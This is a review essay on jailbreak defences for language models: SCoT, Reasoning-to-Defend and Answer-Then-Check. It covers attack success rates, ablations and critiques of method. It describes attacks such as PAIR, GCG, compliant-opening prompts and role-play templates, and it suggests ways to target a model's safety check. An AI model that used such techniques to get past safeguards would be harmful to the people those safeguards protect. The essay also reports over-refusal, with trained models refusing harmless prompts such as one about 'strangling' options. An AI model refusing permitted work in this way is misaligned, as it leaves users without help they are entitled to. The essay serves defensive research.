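The first version of the SCoT paper includes a run that kept the analysis but trained only on the short original requests, not the rewritten ones. Averaged over 12 tests, two of them with undisguised requests, attack success on Llama was 4.3% without the rewriting and 1.5% with it. On Mistral it was 5.2% without and 1.3% with. Rewriting therefore lowered attack success by about three to four points. In the revised version of the paper, the analysis made a difference of about the same size, although the set of attacks was different.

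Most of the loss on Llama came from prompts that told the model to start with an affirmative phrase. Without rewriting, these prompts succeeded on 23% of AdvBench requests and 18% of JailbreakBench requests, compared with 1% and 7% for the original Llama model. The training had made the model easier to attack with these prompts, even though it had learned to write an analysis.

That result limits the claim that writing the analysis first protects a model from prompts that demand a compliant opening. A model trained only on short, direct requests may not have learned to keep the format when a prompt contains competing instructions. The six rewriting styles don't include demands for a particular opening, but adding them to the training data still brought the rates down to 1% and 6%, so training on longer and more distracting prompts seems to have been enough.

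### What happens without a retain set

The revised Mistral run without a retain set scored zero on both ability tests. Yang and colleagues treat this run as evidence that the defence fails without harmless examples, but their figures suggest that the model was refusing every request, which makes it unhelpful rather than vulnerable to jailbreaks.

The harmless examples matter because their analyses end in "safe". Without them, every analysis in the training data would end by calling the request dangerous, and the model could minimize its loss by always writing that conclusion, regardless of its summary of the request. Think-Before-Refusal avoided this problem differently, by leaving analysis out of its general examples.

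The first version reported a much milder failure. Without the retain set, Llama's accuracy fell from 85% to 33% on GSM8K and from 73% to 37% on MMLU, while attack success stayed at an average of 1.5%. Mistral kept most of its accuracy in mathematics, scoring 45%, but attacks on it succeeded more often than with the retain set. In both versions, the retain set's harmless examples protected general ability, but Mistral's results for jailbreak resistance point in opposite directions.

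### Comparisons with other defences

Yang and colleagues also compared SCoT with two other defences. Circuit breakers (Zou and colleagues, 2024) change a model's internal activity so that it stops or produces nonsense when it begins a harmful response. R2D2 is a version of Mistral trained against optimised suffixes.

In the first version of the paper, SCoT did better than circuit breakers on persuasive requests. On Llama, appeals to expert opinion, evidence and logic succeeded 12%, 17% and 18% of the time against circuit breakers, and never against SCoT. Circuit breakers did better against GCG, which succeeded 3% of the time on Llama and 11% on Mistral, compared with 8% and 20% against SCoT.

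The GCG comparison is weak because Yang and colleagues copied the baseline figures from the circuit-breaker paper, which used a different setup. Zou and colleagues used requests from HarmBench and its classifier, while Yang and colleagues used AdvBench and judged the responses with Llama Guard 3. The Llama models also differ, since the circuit breakers were added to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an earlier release than Llama-3.1. Some of the copied figures don't match the originals either. For AutoDAN, an attack that evolves prompts over many generations, the original figures are 3.7% for Llama and 21.1% for R2D2, but the SCoT table gives zero for both.

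The results for R2D2 look like a technical error. The first version gives it 0% on both GSM8K and MMLU and a response time of 0.1 seconds on every task, which suggests it was producing almost no text. Zou and colleagues measured an average of 61.2% for the same model on six tests that include these two. If it had scored zero on both, it would have needed about 92% on average across the other four to reach that figure, while ordinary Mistral averaged 65.4% across all six.

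These problems affect the claim that SCoT beats other defences. The comparison between plain refusals and analysis is unaffected because Yang and colleagues trained both versions themselves.

### General ability, speed and false refusals

SCoT reduces accuracy only slightly when the retain set is present. In the first version of the paper, Llama's score fell from 85.2% to 83.4% on GSM8K and from 72.8% to 71.2% on MMLU, and Mistral's scores fell by similar amounts. In the revision, the MMLU scores are inconsistent between tables, so differences of a point or two on that test mean little.

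The model becomes slower because it writes the full check before answering even the simplest question. The first version reports that Llama's average time on a GSM8K problem rose from 4.7 to 11.8 seconds, and Mistral's from 5.6 to 8.8. Responses to harmful requests can become faster, however. Mistral's time on an AdvBench request fell from 11.3 seconds before training to 5.6 afterwards, probably because it stopped writing long harmful answers.

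Yang and colleagues did not test their own models for false refusals with a benchmark such as XSTest or OR-Bench, and neither the main text nor the appendix includes any other test of them. GSM8K and MMLU are not substitutes, since few school mathematics problems sound dangerous. Yang and colleagues were aware of the issue, and suggested that circuit breakers lost accuracy on MMLU by refusing questions with alarming terms.

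SCoT rewrites only its harmful requests, so its training data strongly associates slang, dialect and role play with refusal. Wu and colleagues warn that a model trained this way can learn to refuse the style itself. The model might then refuse a user who asks for a recipe in heavy slang, and the SCoT tests would not reveal it. The method from Wu and colleagues rewrites both harmless and harmful requests in the same seven styles, so the model cannot rely on style to decide whether to refuse.

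The experiments also show that fine-tuning on plain refusals can make a model refuse many more harmless prompts. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 75% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench's hard set, up from 31%, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 26% to 79%. On XSTest, however, Llama's refusals of harmless prompts fell slightly, from 14% to 12%, so a developer who checked only XSTest would have missed the increase.

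Stating the intent seems to reduce this damage but not eliminate it. In an ablation on Qwen, Wu and colleagues found that adding an intent analysis to the target lowered false refusals from 72.7% to 52.9%, still about twice the original model's rate. That intent analysis only restates the request in plain form, without going through a list of harms, so SCoT's checklist could do better or worse.

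## Reasoning-to-Defend: distilled reasoning with a safety tag on each step

A model trained with Safety Chain-of-Thought judges a request once and then answers. *Reasoning-to-Defend* (R2D; Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained chat models to reason for longer and to judge their own reasoning by writing a short safety tag after each step. The models learn from reasoning written by a larger model. The paper first appeared in February 2025, and a conference version in November added a fine-tuned baseline and more tests on reasoning models.

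### Copying a larger model's reasoning

The larger model, or teacher, is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Six chat models learn to imitate it: Llama-3-8B, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and two sizes of Vicuna, an older model built on Llama 2.

1. Give the teacher harmless instructions from Alpaca and harmful requests from AdvBench, along with a standing instruction to tag every step of its reasoning as safe or not.
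2. Keep the whole output: the reasoning trace, its tags and the final answer. This yields 52,000 harmless examples and 520 harmful ones.
3. Run a guard model, which classifies text as safe or unsafe, over each step to improve the tags.
4. Fine-tune the chat model with LoRA to reproduce the trace, tags and answer from the user's request alone.

OpenAI's deliberative alignment also dropped its instructions before training, but those instructions contained safety rules for the model to memorise. The R2D instruction defines the tags but contains no rules about harm, so the teacher decides what is unsafe.

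Harmful requests make up 1% of the data, compared with 10% in Think-Before-Refusal. One pass in batches of 32 takes about 1,640 training steps, and a harmful request appears roughly once in every three batches. But the harmless examples also have safety tags, so every prompt trains the model to judge safety.

The conference version averages the log-probabilities over the trace and over the answer separately. With *r* for the trace, *a* for the answer and *T* for the number of tokens in each, the loss for one example is

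loss = −(1/T_r) Σₜ log P(rₜ | x, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁) − (1/T_a) Σₜ log P(aₜ | x, r, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

If a trace has 200 tokens and the refusal after it has 20, the averaging gives the whole refusal the same weight as the whole trace, so each refusal token counts ten times as much as each trace token. Without the averaging, 200 of the 220 terms would come from the trace.

R2D traces are longer than those of the other methods. One trained model wrote about 270 words of reasoning before answering "How can I kill a Python process?" It considered why someone would want to do this, which operating system they might use and whether they could lose data. Its answer gave working commands for Windows, Linux and macOS, which the Think-Before-Refusal model's answer did not. A chat model that writes this much before answering is close to a small reasoning model, and it needs the same extra computation on every request.

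### Three tags and a guard model

Zhu and colleagues call the tags pivot tokens, because each one marks a point where the model can change course.

- SAFE means that the step is harmless.
- UNSAFE means that the step has become harmful and the model should change its approach.
- RETHINK means that the reasoning may be heading towards something harmful, so the model should look for a safe way to respond.

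The teacher's tags were mostly RETHINK, so the student models would have learned little from them about telling safe steps from unsafe ones. Zhu and colleagues therefore had a version of Llama Guard label the steps as well. Llama Guard only distinguishes safe from unsafe, so the remaining RETHINK tags presumably come from the teacher.

The versions of Llama Guard differ greatly in quality. On full responses, Chao and colleagues found that the original version missed 61% of the harmful ones and Llama Guard 2 missed 11%. Zhu and colleagues do not say which version they used for tagging. They also used Llama Guard 3 to judge the results on JailbreakBench, so their evaluation would not reveal any errors that the tagger and the judge share.

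In one printed example, the prompt tells the model to play Niccolò Machiavelli in a story and asks how to hurt people. The first step of the trace notes that this is dangerous and illegal, and is tagged RETHINK. The next two steps are tagged UNSAFE. One is about the person's possible motives, and the other names some general methods of attack before objecting that this promotes violence. The last two steps, tagged SAFE, turn to resolving conflicts peacefully, and the model refuses.

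As this example shows, a trace can contain harmful material even when the model goes on to refuse, so in the first version of the paper, Zhu and colleagues hid reasoning and answers tagged UNSAFE from the user. This output filter could also stop a harmful answer that the model had failed to refuse. The conference version leaves this step out, and neither version makes clear whether the filter was active during the tests. If it was, some of the improvement may come from the filter rather than the model.

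Neither the tags nor a filter would help when the model labels a harmful answer SAFE. In one failure, the user poses as a security researcher and asks for a blog post on how an attacker could install ransomware on a cash machine, "purely for educational purposes". The model writes no reasoning trace. It first repeats that the post is educational, tags that sentence SAFE, and then describes the attack step by step.

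Another prompt asked for a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types, and told the model to start with "Sure, here is a keylogger script". This time the model started with its usual reasoning and refused. The two cases suggest that the model can reason first, as it was trained to, even when a prompt demands a compliant opening, but that it sometimes skips the reasoning.

### A separate loss for the tags

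Under the distillation loss, a tag is just one token among the many in a step. Getting it wrong barely changes the total, although confusing SAFE with UNSAFE matters far more than choosing a different synonym. R2D adds a second loss, called contrastive pivot optimisation, that applies only to the tags. Let p⁺ be the probability the model gives to the correct tag and p⁻ the probability it gives to the opposite tag. The loss at one tag is

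loss_tag = −log σ(log p⁺ − log p⁻), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

With z = log p⁺ − log p⁻, the exponential e^(−z) equals p⁻/p⁺, so

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + p⁻/p⁺) = p⁺ / (p⁺ + p⁻)

and therefore

loss_tag = −log( p⁺ / (p⁺ + p⁻) )

Suppose the correct tag is UNSAFE, and the model gives UNSAFE a probability of 0.6 and SAFE a probability of 0.3. The loss is −log(0.6/0.9), or about 0.41. If training raises the probability of UNSAFE to 0.8 and lowers that of SAFE to 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.12.

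This loss depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so values of 0.06 and 0.03 also give 0.41, even though the model would then probably write something other than a tag. The distillation loss penalizes this case, because its term for the correct tag, −log p⁺, rises from 0.51 at a probability of 0.6 to 2.81 at 0.06. R2D adds the two losses, so the distillation loss trains the model to write a tag at the end of a step and the other loss strengthens its preference for the correct tag.

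The formula works like preference training on a single token. It needs a pair of opposite tags, but R2D has three. Zhu and colleagues do not define the opposite of RETHINK, the tag meant to make the model reconsider, so it is unclear how the loss handles it.

### Results on JailbreakBench

Zhu and colleagues tested the six models on JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests with three attacks: PAIR, the suffix attack GCG, and a hand-written jailbreak from a website that collected such prompts. The safety-tuned baseline in the conference version follows Bianchi and colleagues' *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, which mixes safety examples into general instruction data. Each cell lists the attack success rates (%) for the original model, the safety-tuned baseline and R2D, in that order.

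| Model | PAIR | GCG | Hand-written jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 52 / 2 / 1 | 36 / 2 / 2 | 46 / 7 / 4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 62 / 0 / 0 | 68 / 1 / 0 | 92 / 0 / 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66 / 0 / 0 | 90 / 41 / 0 | 32 / 0 / 0 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 40 / 46 / 11 | 53 / 43 / 5 | 66 / 32 / 17 |
| Vicuna-7B | 52 / 12 / 4 | 28 / 4 / 0 | 92 / 31 / 37 |
| Vicuna-13B | 38 / 1 / 2 | 89 / 16 / 0 | 98 / 31 / 12 |

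R2D lowers the average attack success rate over all 18 cells from 61% to 5%. The hand-written jailbreak is the hardest of the three attacks to stop, and it still succeeds 17% of the time on Mistral and 37% on Vicuna-7B.

The safety-tuned baseline averages 15%, so safety tuning without any reasoning achieves most of the improvement. On Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, the two methods never differ by more than three points, which is too little to mean much on 100 prompts. About half of R2D's advantage over the baseline comes from Mistral, where safety tuning did little. Most of the rest comes from GCG on Qwen2.5-14B and from the attacks on Vicuna-13B.

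The first version of the paper compared R2D only with defences that screen or alter the prompt. R2D looked stronger in this comparison, partly because most of these defences do little against jailbreaks in fluent language. A perplexity filter, for example, rejects text to which a language model assigns very low probability. It held GCG's gibberish suffixes to 4% or less on every model but hardly affected PAIR or the hand-written jailbreak. SmoothLLM, which compares the responses to several copies of the prompt with random character changes, failed against PAIR on most models.

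Erase-and-Check, which deletes parts of the prompt and runs Llama Guard on what remains, was the best of this group, with an average attack success rate of 22%. On Mistral it did as well as R2D, at about 11%. On Vicuna-7B it did better than R2D against the hand-written jailbreak, at 23% compared with 37%.

The students also became harder to attack than their teacher, the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Zhu and colleagues reported in the first version of the paper that, without its safety instruction, the teacher gave harmful responses to 17% of the PAIR prompts, 17% of the GCG prompts and 28% of the hand-written ones. After R2D training, only Vicuna-7B did worse, and only on the hand-written jailbreak. The students had learned from reasoning that the teacher wrote under the safety instruction, so they may have kept a caution that the teacher shows only with that instruction.

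### What these attacks leave out

All three attacks were transferred, meaning their prompts were prepared against models without the defence. Chao and colleagues warn that such attacks give only a lower bound on how often a determined attacker would succeed. Someone attacking an R2D model directly could search for a prompt that makes it tag its steps SAFE, or one that makes it skip the trace, as the cash-machine prompt did.

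The hand-written attack is also narrow, because JailbreakBench inserts each of the 100 requests into the same story, a template called "Always Intelligent and Machiavellian". A model that learns to recognize this story as an attack will refuse nearly all of the requests, while one that doesn't will fail on many. A rate of 17% or 37% therefore measures resistance to this template, and could be quite different for another role-play prompt.

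R2D's training requests overlap with the JailbreakBench test. The training data includes 520 requests from AdvBench, which is also the source of 18 of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful behaviours. The R2D models had therefore probably seen those 18 before, in plain form and followed by a refusal. Another 27 behaviours came from HarmBench and a related competition, and Chao and colleagues wrote the other 55.

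The overlap is too small to explain the results. In the worst case, every remaining success would be among the 82 behaviours from other sources. Mistral's rate on the hand-written jailbreak would then be 17 out of 82, or 21% instead of 17%, and Llama's would be 5% instead of 4%. The original rates were 66% and 46%.

R2D trained only on AdvBench's blunt requests, without rewriting them as slang or role play, so the jailbreak wording in the tests was new to the models. On Llama, by contrast, Safety Chain-of-Thought had to train on rewritten requests to withstand prompts that demand a compliant opening.

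### HarmBench results

On HarmBench, Zhu and colleagues compared each R2D model only with its original version, using 400 harmful behaviours and four attacks. ZeroShot uses an outside language model to write attack prompts without examples, and FewShot does the same with examples. The other two attacks are PAIR and AutoDAN, which evolves its prompts. The results below are averages over the six models.

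| Attack | Original | R2D | Models with no improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroShot | 28% | 2% | None |
| FewShot | 29% | 3% | Llama-3-8B (2% before and after) |
| PAIR | 31% | 15% | Vicuna-7B (16%) and Vicuna-13B (21%) |
| AutoDAN | 52% | 7% | Qwen2-7B (18%) |

The defense is weakest against PAIR. After training, Qwen2-7B gave harmful responses to PAIR 0% of the time on JailbreakBench but 20% of the time on HarmBench. For Qwen2.5-14B, the rates were 0% and 17%. These increases can't be explained by PAIR being generally stronger on HarmBench, because it was less effective there than on JailbreakBench against the original versions of both models.

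The two tests differ in their requests, in how the attack prompts were prepared and in the judge. HarmBench's classifier marked 27% of harmless responses as harmful in Chao and colleagues' comparison, so some of the remaining successful attacks may be refusals or safe answers that it misclassified. Zhu and colleagues did not score both sets of responses with the same judge, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the scoring.

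### What the tags add to the reasoning

Zhu and colleagues tested which parts of R2D matter by training four of the chat models without the contrastive loss, and then without both the contrastive loss and the tags. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the three JailbreakBench attacks.

| Model | Original | Reasoning only | Reasoning and tags | Full R2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 45% | 4% | 3% | 2% |
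| Qwen2-7B | 74% | 13% | 8% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 53% | 25% | 19% | 11% |
| Vicuna-7B | 57% | 44% | 31% | 14% |

Across the four models, training on reasoning without tags lowers the average attack success rate from 57% to 22%. Adding the tags lowers it to 15%, and adding the contrastive loss as well lowers it to 7%. Reasoning alone protected Mistral and Vicuna poorly against the Machiavelli story, which still succeeded on 52% of requests to Mistral and 82% to Vicuna, compared with 17% and 37% with full R2D.

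The tags helped Llama little. Without them, its rate fell by one point under both PAIR and GCG, and rose from 4% to 12% on the hand-written jailbreak. Llama is an exception to both parts of the paper's claim that leaving out the tags or the contrastive loss "consistently" makes the models easier to attack. Mistral's GCG rate was also 5% with or without the contrastive loss.

One possible reason for the large effect on Vicuna is that a role-play prompt can lead the model to reason in character. Reasoning written in Machiavelli's voice may never address harm, while the tags require the model to rate the safety of each step. Another possible reason, though a less interesting one, is the output filter. If Zhu and colleagues hid UNSAFE text during these tests, removing the tags would also have disabled the filter, and the ablation would partly measure the effect of losing it.

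### Does the model need to write the reasoning?

Every version in the ablation keeps the reasoning, so the ablation cannot show what the reasoning contributes. To measure that, Zhu and colleagues would have needed a model trained on the same 52,520 prompts with direct answers to the harmless requests and plain refusals of the harmful ones. The safety-tuned baseline is the closest comparison, but it uses different safety prompts and does not learn from the 70-billion-parameter teacher. Its poor results on Mistral could be due to any of these differences.

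Most of the gain in Safety Chain-of-Thought came from plain refusals. The same could be true of R2D, particularly for Llama and Qwen2-7B, where the safety-tuned baseline already stops nearly every attack.

A test on reasoning models gives some support to this. Zhu and colleagues applied R2D to two smaller DeepSeek-R1 models and to Qwen's QwQ-32B, then cut the trained models' reasoning short. This reduced the average response from about 430 words to about 30. Over the three JailbreakBench attacks, the average success rate was 50% for the original models, 7% for the R2D models with full reasoning and 11% with the reasoning cut short. About nine-tenths of the improvement therefore remained when the models wrote almost no reasoning.

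Much of R2D's effect seems to come from the changed parameters, which favour refusal even without a trace. This makes it less likely that R2D works mainly by having the model think a request through before it answers. Training on the reasoning may still have helped produce that change, and the written trace did matter for some attacks. On the hand-written jailbreak, QwQ's rate rose from 7% to 16% without it. The chat models, which had no reasoning habit before R2D, were not tested this way and might depend more on the trace.

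Plain instructions also came close to R2D on these attacks. Zhu and colleagues tried two prompts on four chat models without training them further. Self-Reminder tells the model to respond responsibly, and the other prompt tells it to analyse the user's intention first. Averaged over the three attacks, success rates were about 11% with Self-Reminder, 9% with the intention prompt and 7% with R2D. The intention prompt matched R2D on Mistral and Vicuna, and R2D's advantage came from Llama and Qwen2-7B. The paper calls R2D's rates "significantly lower" than those of both prompts, which overstates these differences.

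Yeo and colleagues had found prompting much weaker than training. Attack prompts prepared in advance against another model are easier to stop than prompts an attacker keeps revising, so the transferred attacks in the R2D tests may have made both the simple instructions and R2D look more effective than they are.

### False refusals and general ability

Zhu and colleagues tested six models for false refusals on XSTest and got mixed results. After training, Qwen2.5-14B fully answered 12 more of the 250 harmless prompts, an increase of 4.8 percentage points. Qwen2-7B and Mistral answered about as many as before. All three refused more of the harmful prompts.

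Llama and Vicuna did less well. In the first version of the paper, Zhu and colleagues reported that these models "may be prone to over-refusing" after R2D training. They blamed a high proportion of refusals in the models' pre-training data but did not measure it, and developers usually add refusals later, during safety tuning. In the conference version, they conclude that R2D does not lead to over-refusal, but they show XSTest results only for the Qwen models and Mistral, so the conclusion holds for at most three of the six models.

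One failure printed in the paper shows how a trace can lead to a false refusal. The user asked how to "strangle options" to make money, meaning a trade that combines two financial contracts. In its first step, the model mentioned the financial meaning but defined it wrongly, and it tagged the step RETHINK. In the next step, it brought up insider trading and market manipulation and tagged the step UNSAFE. It then refused and offered to discuss legal ways to invest.

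Unlike Llama 2 in its reply about Call of Duty, the model stated the harmless meaning first here, but it still refused. RETHINK prompts the model to look for a danger it may have missed, which can lead it to invent a danger in an innocent question.

XSTest may also be too easy to reveal all the over-refusal, as it was for Llama in Wu and colleagues' experiments. Zhu and colleagues did not use OR-Bench or JailbreakBench's own harmless requests.

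Training on 52,000 reasoning traces slightly reduced general ability on the tests used here. All six chat models lost accuracy on MMLU, from 0.2 points for Llama-3-8B to 3.2 for Qwen2-7B. Across seven multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense, the largest drop was 3.4 points, and a few scores rose. The test software normally scores such questions by comparing the probabilities of the listed answers, without letting the model write anything first. The scores therefore suggest that training did little harm to what the models know, but they probably don't reflect any benefit from reasoning before answering. Problems solved step by step, such as those in GSM8K, would have tested that better.

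## Answer-Then-Check: draft an answer, judge it, then reply

In Answer-Then-Check, the model summarises the answer it would give, checks that summary against a safety policy, and then replies or refuses. Safety Chain-of-Thought, by contrast, judges the request before the model has worked out an answer. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) developed Answer-Then-Check at ByteDance Seed, a research group at the Chinese company behind TikTok. They described it in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, first posted in September 2025 and revised in March 2026. Their public dataset, ReSA, contains 80,426 training examples in this format.

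### Why draft the answer first

A jailbreak disguises a harmful request, but the attacker still wants a usable answer, so a model may recognise the harm more easily once it has drafted one. For example, a user might ask what a character in a heist story would pack to remove a red octagon from a street corner at night. The request reads as fiction, but the answer would list tools for cutting down a stop sign.

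An earlier defence used the same idea without any training. In *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) had a language model read a response and guess the request that led to it. They then gave the guessed request to the original model and, if the model refused it, refused the user's request too. The guessed request tends to state the attacker's real aim because the attacker does not write it.

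Answer-Then-Check does this within a single response. The draft replaces the request summary used in Safety Chain-of-Thought, but the check still depends on the original prompt, so a disguise can mislead it. In one of Cao and colleagues' baselines, Llama Guard 3 screened the original Llama model's answers to a fixed set of jailbreaks and was given the disguised prompt with each answer. Screening lowered the attack success rate only from 65% to 54%. When the same guard model judged the results, it received the plain request instead and flagged many answers it had let through, so the disguise had made harmful answers much harder to detect.

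### The format, with an example

The left column below shortens a response that a trained model gave. The right column applies the same template to the invented stop-sign request.

| Part | "Can you tell me how to kill the lights in my room?" | The heist-story request |
|---|---|---|
| Draft (hidden) | I will list ways to turn off the lights, such as wall switches, dimmers, phone apps, pull chains and the circuit breaker, with steps for each. | I will list tools for cutting through a metal signpost. |
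| Check (hidden) | The plan gives general information about a household task. It does not break the rules on violent crime, non-violent crime or specialised advice, so I can answer. | The plan helps someone destroy a traffic sign, which breaks the rule on non-violent crime. I will not respond. |
| Visible reply | Flip the wall switch, turn down the dimmer, use the app or pull the chain. As a last resort, switch off the circuit at the breaker. | Sorry, I cannot answer as it violates my output policy. |

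The draft can also prevent a false refusal. Cao and colleagues gave the question about the lights to STAIR-DPO, another safety-trained model, which analyses the question before answering. Its analysis raised the possibility that the user might want to damage the light fittings, and it refused. A draft about wall switches makes that reading less likely.

### Building the 80,000 examples

The pipeline uses ordinary chat models and no reasoning models.

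1. Start with WildJailbreak, a public collection of 262,000 prompts. It contains harmful and harmless requests, both in plain form and written as jailbreaks.
2. Apply three more attacks, PAIR, PAP and GPTFuzzer, to 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless plain requests each. PAP rewrites a request as a persuasive appeal, and GPTFuzzer evolves jailbreak templates.
3. Generate a full answer to every prompt. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answers the harmless ones. For the harmful ones, which most chat models would refuse, the pipeline uses Dolphin, a version of Qwen2 trained without refusals.
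4. Keep a harmful prompt only if Llama-Guard-3-8B classifies its answer as unsafe, and a harmless prompt only if it classifies the answer as safe.
5. Have Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct summarise each answer in one to five sentences. This summary becomes the draft.
6. Use Llama-Guard-3-8B to label each harmful prompt with the policy it breaks, such as privacy or violent crime. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct receives that policy and explains how the draft violates it. For harmless prompts, it receives the full list of 14 policies and explains why the draft violates none.
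7. Remove examples in which the analysis contradicts its own conclusion.

ReSA contains 12,412 plain harmful requests, 22,763 harmful jailbreaks, 16,179 plain harmless requests and 29,072 harmless requests written like jailbreaks. Because of the last group, more than half of the prompts that look like jailbreaks are harmless, which reduces the risk, present in Safety Chain-of-Thought, that a model learns to refuse prompts because of their style.

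Requests about self-harm have different training targets, because a flat refusal may be the wrong response to someone in distress. In 524 examples, the visible reply declines to give harmful details but offers support and directs the user to help. ByteDance Seed's *Reasoned Safety Alignment* web page shows a request presented as research for a crime novel. The trained model refuses to give instructions, offers to help with the emotional side of the scene and mentions crisis hotlines. On 153 test prompts, two larger language models rated such supportive replies better than plain refusals 88% to 95% of the time.

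### Attack success against the refusal-trained baseline

Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ReSA. For the baseline, they trained the same models on all 262,000 WildJailbreak examples, whose responses come mostly from GPT-3.5 and include no draft or check. They tested the models on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark. Each cell gives attack success rates in percent for the original model, the refusal-trained baseline and Answer-Then-Check, in that order. These rates are converted from the paper's figures, which give the share of responses that Llama Guard 3 judged safe.

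| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 0 / 1 / 1 | 3 / 1 / 1 |
| PAIR, prepared against GPT-4o-mini | 65 / 55 / 10 | 78 / 66 / 16 |
| PAIR, run against each model | 74 / 67 / 30 | 89 / 72 / 28 |
| PAP | 35 / 24 / 3 | 61 / 31 / 5 |
| GPTFuzzer | 86 / 6 / 4 | 81 / 1 / 2 |
| ReNeLLM | 34 / 32 / 12 | 91 / 45 / 15 |
| TAP | 58 / 40 / 15 | 83 / 59 / 14 |
| DeepInception | 48 / 2 / 1 | 63 / 5 / 2 |
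| Average | 50 / 28 / 10 | 69 / 35 / 10 |

The largest gains are against attacks that refusal training barely affected. The training data was built without ReNeLLM, which rewrites requests and places them inside other tasks, or TAP, which searches through a tree of possible prompts. PAIR remains the strongest attack when it can keep revising its prompt against the trained model.

Llama Guard 3 filtered the data, labelled it and judged the results, so its mistakes could favour the method. Two other judges gave the same ranking but different rates. The HarmBench classifier gave the baseline an average rate of 15% on Llama and 21% on Qwen, compared with 4% and 5% for Answer-Then-Check.

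The paper also tested the suffix attack GCG on Qwen, with 50 requests. Llama Guard 3 judged that the attack succeeded 24% of the time against the baseline and 0% against Answer-Then-Check. The 0% means little, because GCG searched for suffixes that made the model begin its hidden section with "Sure". Such a start is harmless, since the model is supposed to draft an answer there before deciding whether to give it. As with Safety Chain-of-Thought, a better attack would target the check.

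### How much comes from the format

The baseline differs from ReSA in both prompts and format, so Cao and colleagues trained a version of Qwen on only the 63,000 ReSA examples that came from WildJailbreak. Its average attack success rate was 25%, compared with 35% for the baseline and 10% for the full method. The new format and the new answers that came with it therefore account for about 10 points of the improvement, and the PAIR, PAP and GPTFuzzer examples account for about 14. Varied attack prompts also produced much of the improvement in Safety Chain-of-Thought.

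The WildJailbreak-only version did worse than the baseline against GPTFuzzer, which succeeded 25% of the time against that version and 1% of the time against the baseline, as measured by the HarmBench classifier. This contradicts the paper's claim that the version was better than the baseline against every attack. The format did help against TAP, which neither version had seen in training. Measured with Llama Guard 3, TAP's success rate was 26%, compared with 59% for the baseline.

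These runs do not show whether drafting an answer works better than analysing the request. The paper's own version of OpenAI's deliberative alignment provides a more direct test. Its training examples use the ReSA prompts and analyses written by the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but they check the request without drafting an answer. The prepared PAIR prompts succeeded 15% of the time against this version and 10% against Answer-Then-Check, while PAP succeeded 4% and 3% of the time. With 313 requests, the five-point gap on PAIR is about 1.9 standard errors, and the gap on PAP could easily be chance. Both models answered 97% of XSTest's harmless prompts.

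The evidence for drafting an answer before judging it is modest, because most of the improvement over the refusal-trained model also appears when the model analyses only the request. The paper does not include this comparison for attacks that adapt to the trained model, where a draft might help more.

### False refusals, general ability and speed

The next table gives compliance rates on harmless prompts in the first three rows and accuracy in the last three, all in percent. OKTest is Shi and colleagues' set of harmless questions with alarming words, and WJ-Eval contains harmless prompts written like jailbreaks. The values in each cell are in the same order as before.

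| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 93.6 / 94.8 / 97.2 | 94.4 / 94.8 / 96.4 |
| OKTest | 85.0 / 85.7 / 88.7 | 85.0 / 83.0 / 88.7 |
| WJ-Eval | 99.2 / 96.4 / 99.2 | 99.2 / 97.2 / 98.4 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 69.1 / 62.2 / 66.3 | 74.7 / 69.0 / 72.4 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 50.6 / 42.6 / 49.0 | 77.0 / 70.4 / 74.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 65.9 / 58.5 / 64.0 | 82.3 / 76.8 / 79.3 |

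Answer-Then-Check did better than the baseline on every test for both models. On XSTest, the differences are only four to six prompts out of 250, but they are in the same direction as those on the other two sets. The WJ-Eval results are direct evidence that the method does not make models refuse harmless requests written in unusual styles. Cao and colleagues did not use OR-Bench, which is harder.

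The trained models lost one to three points on the ability tests, while the baseline lost five to eight. Better training answers, rather than the check, could explain the difference. The harmless answers in ReSA come from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, while those in the baseline's data come mostly from GPT-3.5, a much older model.

Writing a draft and a check also takes time. On MATH500, Qwen's average response grew from 550 to 911 tokens, and the test took 77 seconds instead of 58. Adding 1,000 ordinary instructions with direct answers to the training data taught the model to skip the check on normal questions, which brought the average down to 600 tokens. But for Llama, the added examples raised the success rate of the prepared PAIR prompts from 10% to 14%.

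### How few examples are enough

Cao and colleagues also trained Qwen on random subsets of ReSA. The attack success rates below are averages over plain requests, the prepared PAIR prompts, PAP and DeepInception. The compliance rates are averages over the three sets of harmless prompts.

| Training data | Attack success | Compliance on harmless prompts | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 51% | 93% | 78% |
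| WildJailbreak, 262,000 | 26% | 92% | 72% |
| ReSA, 100 | 12% | 87% | 72% |
| ReSA, 500 | 11% | 91% | 75% |
| ReSA, 1,000 | 8% | 90% | 77% |
| ReSA, 5,000 | 8% | 95% | 76% |
| ReSA, 80,426 | 6% | 94% | 76% |

After training on 500 examples, the model was already much harder to attack than the baseline trained on more than 500 times as many. The paper calls the results comparable to those from the full dataset, which is fair for general ability but generous for safety, since attacks succeeded almost twice as often as with all the data. False refusals fell more slowly, from about 9% of harmless prompts after 500 examples to 5% after 5,000.

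The small runs went through their data 15 times, compared with twice for the full set, so the 500-example run still processed 7,500 examples, counting repeats. Their tests also left out the adaptive attacks, PAIR and TAP, which were among the hardest for the fully trained model. One explanation for the result is that the original model can already recognise most harmful content, and a few hundred examples teach it to write the check and act on it. That would fit the Think-Before-Refusal results, where 200 reflections were enough to change a model's behaviour.

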